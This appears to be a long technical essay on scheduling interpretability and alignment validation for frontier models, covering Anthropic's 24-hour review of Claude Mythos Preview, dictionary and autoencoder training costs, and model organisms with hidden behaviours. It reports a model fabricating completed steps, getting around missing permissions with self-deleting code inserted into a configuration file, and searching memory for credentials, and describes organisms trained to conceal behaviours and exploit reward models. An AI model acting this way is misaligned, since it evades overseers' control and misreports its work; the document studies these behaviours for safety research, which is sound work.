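It is safer to use an earlier model to debug procedures than to draw conclusions about the new one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives less weight than before to experience with earlier models, because the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases. Anthropic had also tried to train misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. It has limited confidence that this result applies to Mythos Preview,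 because the newer model is so much more capable.

Even a debugged procedure can break on a new model. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, discovered that some of its Claude 5 runs labelled "without thinking" had included thinking. In the newer models, thinking, which means reasoning in writing before answering, is on unless the tester turns it off. Anthropic had published the mislabelled results in earlier system cards. A rehearsal on an older model, with the old default, would not have revealed the problem.

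### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review because it worried that such a capable model might damage the company's internal systems. During the review, only a small testing group could use the first deployable version, and Anthropic kept it out of internal agent tools such as Claude Code.

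Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel. Anthropic lists most of them:

- a larger than usual automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a second version that steered the model away from the idea that it was in a test
- tests of its ability to evade safeguards, and checks for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities
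- a measurement of how much it could reason in a single pass, without writing anything down
- a replay of one week of real prompts from the company's internal coding agents
- a review of its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys

The team then combined the findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before they allowed agentic use. Both steps had to wait for the assessments. The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. It also found that the model sometimes made up steps it claimed to have completed.

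The worst behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored internal use. In one session, an early version of the model got around missing permissions by inserting code into a configuration file, and designed that code to remove itself after running. Anthropic calls the review a coarse go/no-go check and says it did not test long agent sessions hard enough. The automated auditor struggled to fake very long transcripts. Restricting access to a small group also reduced the variety of situations the model met, and the short deadline encouraged people to look for the most blatant failures.

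Attempts to get around restrictions were also rare, with later monitoring finding them in fewer than 0.01% of responses. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 responses, a team needs about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Agents can collect these in parallel, but they can't shorten a long session. If each session takes eight hours, a team can run only three in a row per day, which leaves two chances to improve the test based on earlier sessions.

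The company later concluded that it should have tried out its tests on an even earlier snapshot to find the technical problems. It planned to repeat the review for future models. The cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 have no section on a comparable review, so they don't show whether the window has changed.

In the assumed campaign, even the fast version of dictionary training takes two days, so a team reviewing a new snapshot in 24 hours would have to use a dictionary from an older one. Steering is easier because it doesn't need a dictionary. For its work on grader awareness, Anthropic obtained directions by comparing the model's activations on "The Assistant is writing code:" with its activations on similar sentences that mentioned grading. A team can recompute such a direction on every new snapshot instead of relying on an old one.

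### How to tell whether an old tool still works

A sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint may not suit another. Bayazit and colleagues instead used a crosscoder, which learns one set of features shared by several checkpoints, with separate weights for encoding and reconstructing each checkpoint's activations. Researchers can then see which features persist across checkpoints. But a crosscoder needs activations from every checkpoint it covers, so researchers can't finish training it until the last checkpoint exists.

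Their crosscoders rebuilt activations from early and late checkpoints quite well, which suggests that checkpoints from one training run have enough in common to share a dictionary if someone refits the weights. The experiment did not test whether a dictionary trained on a base model, which has only been pretrained, works unchanged on the chat version, which would be more convenient. Anthropic used one sparse autoencoder with several versions of Mythos Preview, which suggests that its researchers expected some transfer, but it did not report the tool's accuracy in its description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the impression that natural language autoencoders transfer, but they did not study this carefully either.

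A poor fit should show up first in reconstruction. Researchers replace the new checkpoint's activations with the dictionary's approximations and measure how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises. For the crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues, the loss mostly rose by less than 0.2. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.2 means the model assigns the correct token about 18% less probability on average. Whether the dictionary transfers depends on how the rise compares with that on the old checkpoint. If the loss rises by 0.1 on the old checkpoint and by 0.5 on the new one, the dictionary no longer fits.

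Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features still mean the same thing, so someone also has to check which texts now activate them and whether steering with them still has the same effect. Steering results are easy to misread. When Mythos Preview had searched another program's memory for login credentials, Anthropic found that adding or subtracting a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced the searching. With the feature subtracted, the model went about the task by ordinary means, and with enough of it added, the model was more likely to refuse. In other cases, a moderate amount of a feature increased the bad behaviour and a large amount reduced it. A team that steers the old and new checkpoints at only one strength could mistake a small shift in sensitivity for a reversed effect, so it should test both at several strengths.

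If a feature seems to disappear from a new checkpoint, the team needs a second tool before it concludes that the model has lost the concept. Anthropic could not measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, although a natural language autoencoder detected it and simple directions supported the result. The sparse autoencoders' dictionary may have lacked the right features, or the researchers may have failed to recognise them. Natural language autoencoders can keep producing fluent text even when they no longer fit the model, so the team should recheck them on a testbed.

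### What a new checkpoint costs on day 13

In the fastest version of the assumed campaign, the dictionary is ready on day 2, the experiments end on day 8, review ends on day 13 and replication ends on day 21. If the developer replaces the checkpoint on day 13, just as review ends, and the team starts over, it finishes on day 34 (13 + 21).

The replacement delays the finish by 13 days compared with the plan, to day 34. A team that had waited for the new checkpoint would also have finished on day 34, so the team that started early lost work and computing time but no calendar time. Agents reduce the lost labor, but not the lost computation or the reviewers' five days.

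The team can do better with a short confirmatory test. Suppose it takes two days to check the old dictionary on the new checkpoint, repeat the few experiments the claim depends on, and have a reviewer compare the results with limits set earlier. If the claim passes, the team goes straight to eight days of replication on the new checkpoint and finishes on day 13 + 2 + 8 = 23.

| What the team does | Finish if the claim passes | Finish if it fails |
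|---|---|---|
| Wait for the new checkpoint and then start | Day 34 | Day 34 |
| Start early and redo everything on day 13 | Day 34 | Day 34 |
| Start early, run the test, restart only if it fails | Day 23 | Day 36 |
| Start early, run the test and restart at the same time | Day 23 | Day 34 |

If p is the probability of passing, running the test before deciding whether to restart gives an expected finish of 36 − 13p days. This is faster than an immediate restart when p is above 2/13, or about 15%. Running the test and the restart in parallel is at least as fast whether the test passes or fails, if the team has enough GPUs to train a new dictionary that it may not need. Extra agents help here because they can prepare the full set of experiments while the test is still running.

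Passing the test is weaker evidence than a full set of new experiments. If a claim passes wrongly and the team has to start over when replication fails on day 23, the team finishes on day 44. The test therefore needs enough data. Suppose the claim is that a model recognises 26% of benchmark problems as tests. With 50 new transcripts, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, and with 200 it is about 6. The extra 150 transcripts add little elapsed time because they can all be generated in parallel.

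The team should choose the experiments, sample size and passing thresholds before the new checkpoint arrives. By day 13 everyone will want the claim to pass, and agents can try many versions of a test in an afternoon. A false claim with a 5% chance of passing each version has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent versions.

The test is more useful the later the replacement comes, because a full restart loses three days on day 3 and 20 days on day 20. If a new checkpoint arrives every two weeks, a team that always restarts its 21-day chain can't finish until the replacements stop. The developer can prevent this by freezing the weights at least 21 days before it has to decide on release. If it then discovers a serious fault, it has to choose between postponing the decision and correcting the model without time for a full validation.

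## Training dictionaries on a frontier model

Once a team has the checkpoint, it needs to train a dictionary to read the checkpoint's activations. People or agents can set up the training in an afternoon. A program then adjusts the dictionary's weights up to several million times, each time starting from the previous result. Adding agents doesn't shorten that sequence, although adding chips or using them better can speed up each adjustment.

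### Collecting the activations

To train a dictionary, the team first runs a large amount of text through the model and records the activations at the layer it wants to study. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) did this for Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Each dictionary learned from 4 to 16 billion activations, one per token of text. Eight billion activations from one place in the 9-billion-parameter model fill about 110 terabytes, and the whole project stored about 22 petabytes.

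A team can also stream activations, using each batch once and discarding it. Lieberum and colleagues stored theirs because keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once, and they wanted to retrain dictionaries at will. Streaming makes more sense if the disks are slow or if the team already knows exactly which settings it will use. Disks may well be too slow, since training a single dictionary on the 9-billion-parameter model requires reading more than a gibibyte of data per second.

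Many machines can collect activations at once, each processing different texts. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire describes collecting 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. This would take 347 days at 100 tokens per second but a little over a day at 30,000, and Goodfire reached speeds of that order with software designed for serving models to many users. Training could in principle also start before collection finishes, since Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their activations in groups of only about a million, and a dictionary could learn from the first groups while the model is still processing later texts.

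### What the training adjusts

Let x be an activation, a list of n numbers. The first half of a sparse autoencoder turns x into the strengths of M features, where M is much larger than n. The second half adds up the M directions in those proportions to get an approximation, x̂. Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could combine thousands of directions for every activation, and few of them would mean anything individually. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

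At each step, the program takes a batch of activations, computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It then does the same with the next batch.

Nobody knows the best λ in advance, so teams run a sweep, training the same dictionary with several values. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 if each level of sparsity counts separately. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), instead penalises the distance from a target number of active features. A team can then choose the sparsity directly, which should save it from guessing λ, waiting for the run to finish and guessing again.

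McDougall and colleagues measured how much a dictionary's approximations raise the model's prediction loss. They also had a language model describe what a feature responds to, then checked whether a model could use the description to pick out the texts that activate the feature. Agents can run such tests on many dictionaries at once, but there is no agreed measure of a good dictionary.

### How long one run takes

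The elapsed time of a training run is

elapsed time = (activations / batch size) × seconds per step

A run over 16 billion activations has about 3.9 million steps at a batch size of 4,096, which both Gemma Scope releases used. If each step takes 0.1 seconds, the run takes 4.5 days. The fast version of the assumed campaign allows two days, enough for about 7 billion activations at the same speed.

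Training takes roughly 12 × n × M arithmetic operations per activation, so a dictionary with twice as many features needs twice the computation but no extra steps. Splitting the computation across more chips makes each step faster. The chips can split the features, which Lieberum and colleagues found needs little communication. They can also split the batch, but then they have to combine a full set of proposed adjustments at every step.

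One training step for a dictionary with 131,072 features took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. At that speed, a run on 8 billion activations takes about a day. Two thousand such runs would take more than five years in sequence, or one day in parallel on 16,000 chips. A thousand agents could supervise a thousand runs with different settings, but they could not make any single run finish sooner.

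Research on small models often uses much shorter runs. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire measured step times using the smallest Gemma 2 model on a single H100, a GPU common in AI data centres. The table combines those step times with the activation counts from actual runs.

| Dictionary | Activations | Steps | Seconds per step | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
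| 524,288 features, one H100 (chanind-goodfire) | 455 million | 111,000 | 0.26 | 8 hours |
| 131,072 features, eight TPUv3 chips (Lieberum and colleagues) | 8 billion | 2.0 million | 0.045 | 1 day |
| Example with an assumed step time | 16 billion | 3.9 million | 0.1 | 4.5 days |
| 1,048,576 features, one H100 (both sources) | 16 billion | 3.9 million | 0.78 | 35 days |

The last row is a projection because chanind-goodfire ran only 200 steps at that width, to show that it fits on one GPU. Splitting the features perfectly across eight GPUs would cut the time from 35 days to 4.4.

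The eight-hour run is short mainly because it uses 35 times fewer activations than the last one. That may be enough for a small model. Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens can produce a useful dictionary for smaller models, but that a model as large as Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. Someone who has trained dictionaries only on small models could therefore badly underestimate how long a frontier model will take.

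### How far larger batches help

A larger batch reduces the number of steps, at least up to a point. It gives a more accurate estimate of how to adjust the weights, but once the estimate is good, making it better hardly helps. A common approximation for neural networks is

steps needed = S × (1 + C / batch size)

where S is the smallest possible number of steps and C is a "critical" batch size that someone has to measure for each kind of training. Suppose C is 16,384 for the dictionary in the 4.5-day example. If there are enough chips to keep every step at 0.1 seconds, the run changes as follows:

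| Batch size | Steps | Activations used | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.9 million | 16 billion | 4.5 days |
| 16,384 | 1.6 million | 26 billion | 1.8 days |
| 65,536 | 1.0 million | 64 billion | 1.1 days |
| No limit | 0.8 million | No limit | 0.9 days |

The first increase is worthwhile for a team that is short of time. The second saves another 16 hours but needs two and a half times as many activations. Teams would also have to retune any schedules defined in steps. McDougall and colleagues raise the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 50,000 steps, which is a negligible share of a run of 3.9 million steps but not of a much shorter one.

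### How Gemma Scope 2 reused dictionaries

Gemma Scope 2 covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as the first release, and more than a trillion trained parameters. Gemma Scope 2 includes both sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder learns to predict the output of one part of a layer from its input, so it describes what that part computes rather than what an activation contains.

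If every layer gets its own dictionary, total training compute grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the runs don't depend on one another. Tools that cover several layers at once, such as cross-layer transcoders, are harder to train. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, so a model with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 such pairs, which is 10 for four layers and 300 for 24. The number of parameters and the compute used by a simple implementation therefore grow with the square of the number of layers.

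McDougall and colleagues used code that skips inactive features, so computation grew roughly linearly. The number of parameters still grew quadratically, so the researchers spread the parameters over many chips. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. For the larger models, the multi-layer tools cover just four layers.

They also started each multi-layer dictionary from finished single-layer ones. They picked features from the earliest layer onwards, skipping any that seemed to duplicate one they already had. The single-layer dictionaries had to be trained first, but this approach still shortened training because they train faster and are easier to split across chips. In the example they show, the directions stayed fairly close to their starting values, so much of the learning had probably happened before multi-layer training began.

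Training for the chat-model dictionaries similarly started from the base-model dictionaries and continued on conversations the chat models had generated. This helps a validation campaign even more, because the base model exists before post-training begins. A team could spend 4.5 days training a dictionary on the base model while waiting for the final checkpoint. If fine-tuning the dictionary then takes a tenth as many steps, it adds only 11 hours to the critical path.

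The team would have to check that the dictionary covers concepts the model acquired in post-training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on general text and used it to audit the misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5. The autoencoder had features for some of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive that connected them.

### The largest models with published dictionaries

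The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models. The largest has 35 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. Each of its activation vectors has 2,048 numbers, as in the collection's 2-billion-parameter model, so a training step for a dictionary with a given number of features takes the same compute for both. Model size affects the schedule mostly through the compute needed to collect activations and how many the dictionary needs.

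Goodfire has gone much further in model size but not in coverage. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. R1 appears to be the largest model with openly published dictionaries. Open models have since grown to 2.8 trillion parameters with Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

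Developers also train dictionaries on their own frontier models, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview, but outside teams can't download those dictionaries. To check a claim about such a model, an outside team has to get access to the model's activations and then train its own dictionary, which adds the full training time to its schedule.

### Training natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder is trained in two stages, and the second can't start until the first is finished. In the first stage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would probably be tracking at the end of each. One copy of the target model then learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and another learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. Without this stage, the copy that wrote descriptions produced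 nonsense.

The measure of quality was the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a tool that always outputs the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The first stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the first copy writes several descriptions of each activation, and the second copy tries to rebuild the activation from each one. A description gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. The program then adjusts both copies and moves on to the next batch.

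Training a model to describe activations in text takes far fewer steps than training a sparse autoencoder, but each step is much slower. Bazzani and Mossing used 500 steps for Qwen3-8B, each with 256 activations and eight descriptions per activation. That is only 128,000 activations in total, compared with billions for Gemma Scope, but the model had to write 2,048 descriptions per step, each up to 150 tokens long. GPUs can generate many descriptions in parallel, but they must generate the tokens within each description one at a time. The 500 steps therefore require up to 75,000 consecutive passes through the model, plus the work of rebuilding activations and adjusting weights.

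For Gemma-3-27B, the second stage took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues 1.5 days on 16 H100s and raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 GPU-hours, less than the roughly 850 for the million-feature dictionary in the first table. Natural language autoencoders need more compute for larger models because both halves start as copies of the target model, whereas a sparse autoencoder's size depends only on the length of the activations and the number of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the computation and time required for natural language autoencoders may be prohibitive for frontier models, although Anthropic has trained them on its own frontier models.

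Stopping early can save a lot of time. The fraction of variance explained grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount, and the last doubling takes half the run. All of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the tool kept getting better at revealing a secret word that a model was trained to hide, but it got worse at naming the method behind a maths answer. A team that wanted to identify such methods could have skipped the last 80% of the reinforcement learning.

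Other improvements add steps. To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing trained for 50 more steps with an extra reward from a model that checked the descriptions against the text. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, so they now save it for the end.

Running the tool after training also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations so that one description covers many tokens. Averaging over a moderate stretch made it easier to notice that a model was inventing an answer, because signs of invention appeared throughout the made-up passage. It also made the secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mostly at a single token.

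A team that has a tool for a closely related model may be able to skip most of the training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss in reconstruction on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model.

### What the shortcuts give up

A team that already knows which concept it is looking for may not need a dictionary, because it can train a probe on labelled examples, which takes much less compute. A probe might be enough for the claim that Claude recognises tests. But it would not reveal a concept nobody thought to label, such as the suspicion that a user is a native Russian speaker.

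Another option is to use the model's own neurons, the individual units inside each layer, which need no dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons for each token and trained a small correction to the layer's output. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than when transcoders replaced the same part of the model. However, neurons were poor at representing specific concepts. In a search for units that respond to a particular two-word phrase, the best transcoder feature responded to it in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons may therefore be good enough for testing how a late layer affects behaviour, but not for finding a narrow concept.

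Better training methods could reduce the number of activations needed to train a dictionary. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) matched Gemma Scope dictionaries on a benchmark after about 6 million tokens instead of 8 billion. Their method takes longer per activation because it repeatedly refines its estimate of which features are active. But it uses over a thousand times less data, so training could still be faster overall. The result comes from one layer of a model with about 2 billion parameters, and anyone planning to train dictionaries on a frontier model would want to see it on a larger model first.

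Training dictionaries for fewer layers mainly reduces the number of chips needed. It saves time only if the team doesn't have enough chips to train all the layers at once, or if it wants one tool that covers several layers together. It can also cause an audit to miss a finding. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the misaligned Haiku 3.5, a natural language autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the hidden motive. Autoencoders trained two thirds of the way through the model's layers mentioned individual biases but not the motive.

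Chips also work faster with less precise numbers. For a dictionary with 262,144 features, chanind-goodfire cut the time per step from 0.179 to 0.127 seconds by storing the weights with 16 bits and the optimiser's running averages with 8. (The optimiser calculates how far to move each weight.) The lower precision made no detectable difference to the average score on 113 classification tasks. But in a smaller dictionary, it made the reconstruction error 23 times larger on the unusually large activations at the start of a text. Rounding up or down at random, instead of always to the nearest value, reduced the error to about twice its normal size and added less than 2% to the time per step.

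One design also ended up with a different sparsity from the full-precision version, and the difference didn't show in the training loss. A team that notices such a fault only when it evaluates the finished dictionary has to repeat the run. Comparing a short low-precision run with a full-precision one beforehand would be wise.

Agents can shorten the serial part most directly by speeding up kernels, which are small GPU programs. Research agents such as those in AReaL-RSI already optimise kernels, and any time saved per step is saved on all 3.9 million steps. They can do this on an older model, before the new checkpoint exists. Agents may also find simple faults like the one chanind-goodfire discovered, where a few small values kept at full precision forced the largest table in the calculation to use full precision too. Fixing this halved the peak memory.

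But each step also includes work that a faster kernel doesn't speed up. If reading data and communicating between chips take 0.02 seconds of a 0.1-second step, no kernel can make the run more than five times faster. Faster steps also need data sooner, so a run that reads one gibibyte per second from disk would have to read ten if its steps became ten times faster. A new kernel can also contain errors that spoil the dictionary without stopping the run, so someone has to test it before the team relies on it.

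### Agents and training runs need the same chips

The schedule so far holds only if all the runs in a sweep can start together. With a fixed number of GPUs, some may have to wait for others to finish. Suppose a team has 80 GPUs and each 4.5-day run needs eight of them. The team can train ten dictionaries at once and finish a sweep of ten settings in 4.5 days. If its agents propose a thousand settings, the sweep takes about 450 days.

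Short trial runs help, but agents can propose too many of them too. If a trial takes 2% of a full run, a hundred trials take about 22 hours on the 80 GPUs. A thousand take nine days, twice as long as the final run. A trial that short also may not show which setting will be best at the end of a full run.

The agents are language models, so they also need GPUs, as do the models that write example descriptions for natural language autoencoders and grade the results. A developer that adds a thousand agents without adding chips may slow down the training those agents are waiting for.

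Lieberum and colleagues designed their data servers to cope with interruptions, including when other work took chips from a training job. Their system let a delayed job catch up on the data it had missed, but the time was still lost. A team can avoid such delays by reserving chips for the run on the critical path and giving the agents' trial runs whatever is left.

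## Building test models whose right answers are known

A team can't judge from the training score of a dictionary or natural language autoencoder whether its output is correct. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. These tools normally start by learning from Claude's guesses about what a model is tracking, but in this experiment Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions. The resulting tool explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for a normally trained one. Only 0.7% of its claims fitted the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal tool. Anthropic's tool for Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructs activations less accurately than either of them, but 64% of its claims about a text's theme are correct.

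A team therefore has to try its tools on testbeds. Building the testbeds before the campaign starts can shorten the schedule, but how much of that work the team can do early depends on where the right answers come from.

### Networks compiled from programs

One approach is to choose the algorithm first and then build a network that runs it. A researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do, and a compiler called Tracr converts the program into a transformer's weights. Compiled weights look unlike those learned in ordinary training, so InterpBench, a collection of test models, contains networks trained from scratch to carry out the same steps in the same places, with a penalty for using any other part.

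In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) turned 84 of these networks into a test for agents. Together, the networks have 163 relevant components. Each is either an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP, which processes each token separately. The team traced every component back to a variable in the program and described its role by hand. For example, one network computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP marks each x, and an attention head averages the marks.

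The best agent at labeling components chose the correct role from five options for 79% of them, and the best agent at describing whole tasks described 83% correctly. Stronger models usually started with a sensible hypothesis. When they failed, it was more often while testing the hypothesis, because their plans were incomplete or their code crashed.

Agents could write and train hundreds of these networks in parallel. Describing the components by hand is slow, but agents could probably do most of that too, since they could settle any dispute by checking the program. The drawback is that the networks are unrealistically simple, with about two relevant components on average. A tool that fails on them is unlikely to work on a frontier model, but one that succeeds may still fail on a frontier model. Khan and colleagues also tried an addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model, where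 one agent explained eight of ten components correctly. Those explanations were checked against other researchers' analysis, not a known program.

### Synthetic activations, and whether dictionary benchmarks work

To test a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't need a model at all. They can make up activations from directions they have chosen themselves:

activation = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a planted direction, each c is its strength (usually zero), and b is a constant. SynthSAEBench-16k has 16,384 planted directions. Two thirds of them form trees in which a direction can be active only if its parent is, as "poodle" implies "dog". The autoencoder receives only the finished activations, and researchers then compare the directions it learned with the planted ones.

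A program can generate these activations as fast as anyone needs them, so the only slow step is training autoencoders on them. But each activation is built as a sum of a few directions. If a frontier model stores some information differently, tests on these activations can't reveal that an autoencoder misses it.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the synthetic data to check the tests that researchers apply to dictionaries for real models, where nobody knows the true features. He examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard suite. He compared scores with the planted answer, repeated each test with different random seeds, and tracked the scores as dictionaries trained.

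Two of the tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed. The first deletes the features most associated with a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier meant to identify doctors, and measures how much of the bias disappears. The second checks whether deleting features harms the classifier for one concept but not those for related concepts. When the tests deleted 500 features, both scores fell during training, as though an untrained dictionary were better than a trained one. With many features deleted, the first test also gave lower scores to the dictionaries that had recovered more of the planted answer.

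Random noise was also a problem. Targeted probe perturbation with 50 deleted features gave one dictionary an average score of 0.094, but two dictionaries' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run on each to reliably tell them apart. For the most reliable test, which trains small classifiers on 113 datasets, a difference of less than 0.01 is enough. Yet even this test did poorly at separating variants of one design. Across four of these variants, only seven of 34 measures showed differences clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven measure only reconstruction.

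Agents make this worse if they use a noisy test to choose among many dictionaries. Suppose they train 1,000 equally good dictionaries and score each once on spurious correlation removal with 500 deleted features, where scores have a standard deviation of 0.022 across repeated runs. If the noise is roughly normal, the winner will score about 0.07 above the average by luck alone. Repeating the test with new seeds helps, and the repeats can all run at once, so they use more computation but add little elapsed time.

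### Making one model organism

Model organisms are closer to what a safety team wants to study, because they start as real language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B. Each plays PRISM-4, a fictional company's model, and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when the conversation turns to specific legislation.

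After choosing a behaviour, the team trained the model to show it. The first recipe used 3,000 conversations in which the model shows the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The second used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Language models wrote all of this text, and agents can do that writing in parallel. Each training step used eight examples, so the first recipe needs about 750 steps and the second about 5,000, compared with 3.9 million for the dictionary run described earlier. If a step takes ten seconds, the first takes about two hours and the second about 14.

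The team then checked that each test model had its behaviour by giving it 50 scenarios designed to bring that behaviour out. A language model scored the responses, and every test model showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did.

Hiding the behaviour took more work, because many of the model organisms confessed when asked. The team collected confessions from a model that had only been told to play PRISM-4, and had another model rewrite them to reveal nothing. The team then trained the organisms to give the rewritten answers. In half of the organisms, the training also penalised the original confessions, which hid the behaviour better. The team then tried to extract confessions with 50 new prompts.

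The second round of training has to wait for the first, since it adjusts a model that already has the behaviour. A team can collect and rewrite the confessions before the first round finishes, because they come from a model following instructions. With enough GPUs, the team can build 56 organisms in about the time it takes to build one. Adding agents can't bring that time below two rounds of training and the checks after each, and a failed check means another round.

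### Checking that the clues are realistic

An organism can pass these checks and still be a bad test. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran unrelated text through 33 organisms and the models they came from, then subtracted the original models' activations from the organisms'. The differences showed what the organisms had been trained to do, and an agent that read them did much better than one that could only talk to the model. The researchers concluded that ordinary post-training would leave much weaker traces, and advised mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the organisms' training.

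That advice doesn't always work. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained models of about a billion parameters to have harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military conversation. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. The tools they tested included the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated training data made the quirk harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four.

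The training method mattered much more. The most realistic method changed some of the data in the model's original post-training and repeated that stage. It usually produced organisms among the hardest to interpret, but few teams are able to repeat a stage of post-training. A less demanding method is distillation, in which a different base model learns from answers written by a finished organism. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in distilled models, compared with 41.1% in directly trained ones. Distillation can't start until the first organism is finished, so this harder test adds another training run to the sequence.

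An organism can also be damaged in ways that make tools look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes checking that an organism keeps its general knowledge, its ability to chat, and natural-looking reasoning and activations. None of the 11 earlier works it compares measured all of these. In one public collection, the organisms' written reasoning scored less than half as high for naturalness as the original model's. Retraining with DPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, largely repaired this. One tool, the logit lens, shows which words a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It became better at recovering the hidden rule in the organisms whose general abilities had improved most.

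Wang and colleagues also blend the organism's weights with those of the original model:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

The blending weight q leaves the organism unchanged at 1 and removes the planted behaviour at 0. A team can look for the smallest q that keeps the behaviour. Blending takes no further training, so agents can test 20 values of q at once.

It makes sense to score interpretability tools only after such checks. In AuditBench, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each organism 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and then listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. These investigations, up to 11,648 in total, can all run in parallel. For the models that opposed regulation after training on documents and on rewritten answers alone, agents that could only chat succeeded in one run out of 16. Agents succeeded in eight runs with a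 sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles, but they succeeded in 15 with a tool that reads no activations and just forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words.

Overall, agents succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which prompts the model to continue many different pieces of raw text. Tools that read or changed activations helped somewhat on the easiest group of organisms, which had learned from documents and had never been penalised for confessing. These tools made agents slightly worse on average on the organisms that had been penalised. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of organism, because nobody knows which kind is most like a future frontier model.

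### The auditing game with natural language autoencoders

AuditBench didn't include natural language autoencoders, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested theirs on the misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's makers had first trained it on text that included documents about an invented Oxford paper. According to the documents, the paper listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. The makers then trained Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that Haiku knew it was exploiting the scoring system.

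The 12% to 15% success rate mentioned earlier, compared with under 3% with other tools, comes from agents without access to the training data. The text used to train the autoencoder never mentioned the Oxford paper. The natural language autoencoder revealed the motive, which the older sparse autoencoder had missed.

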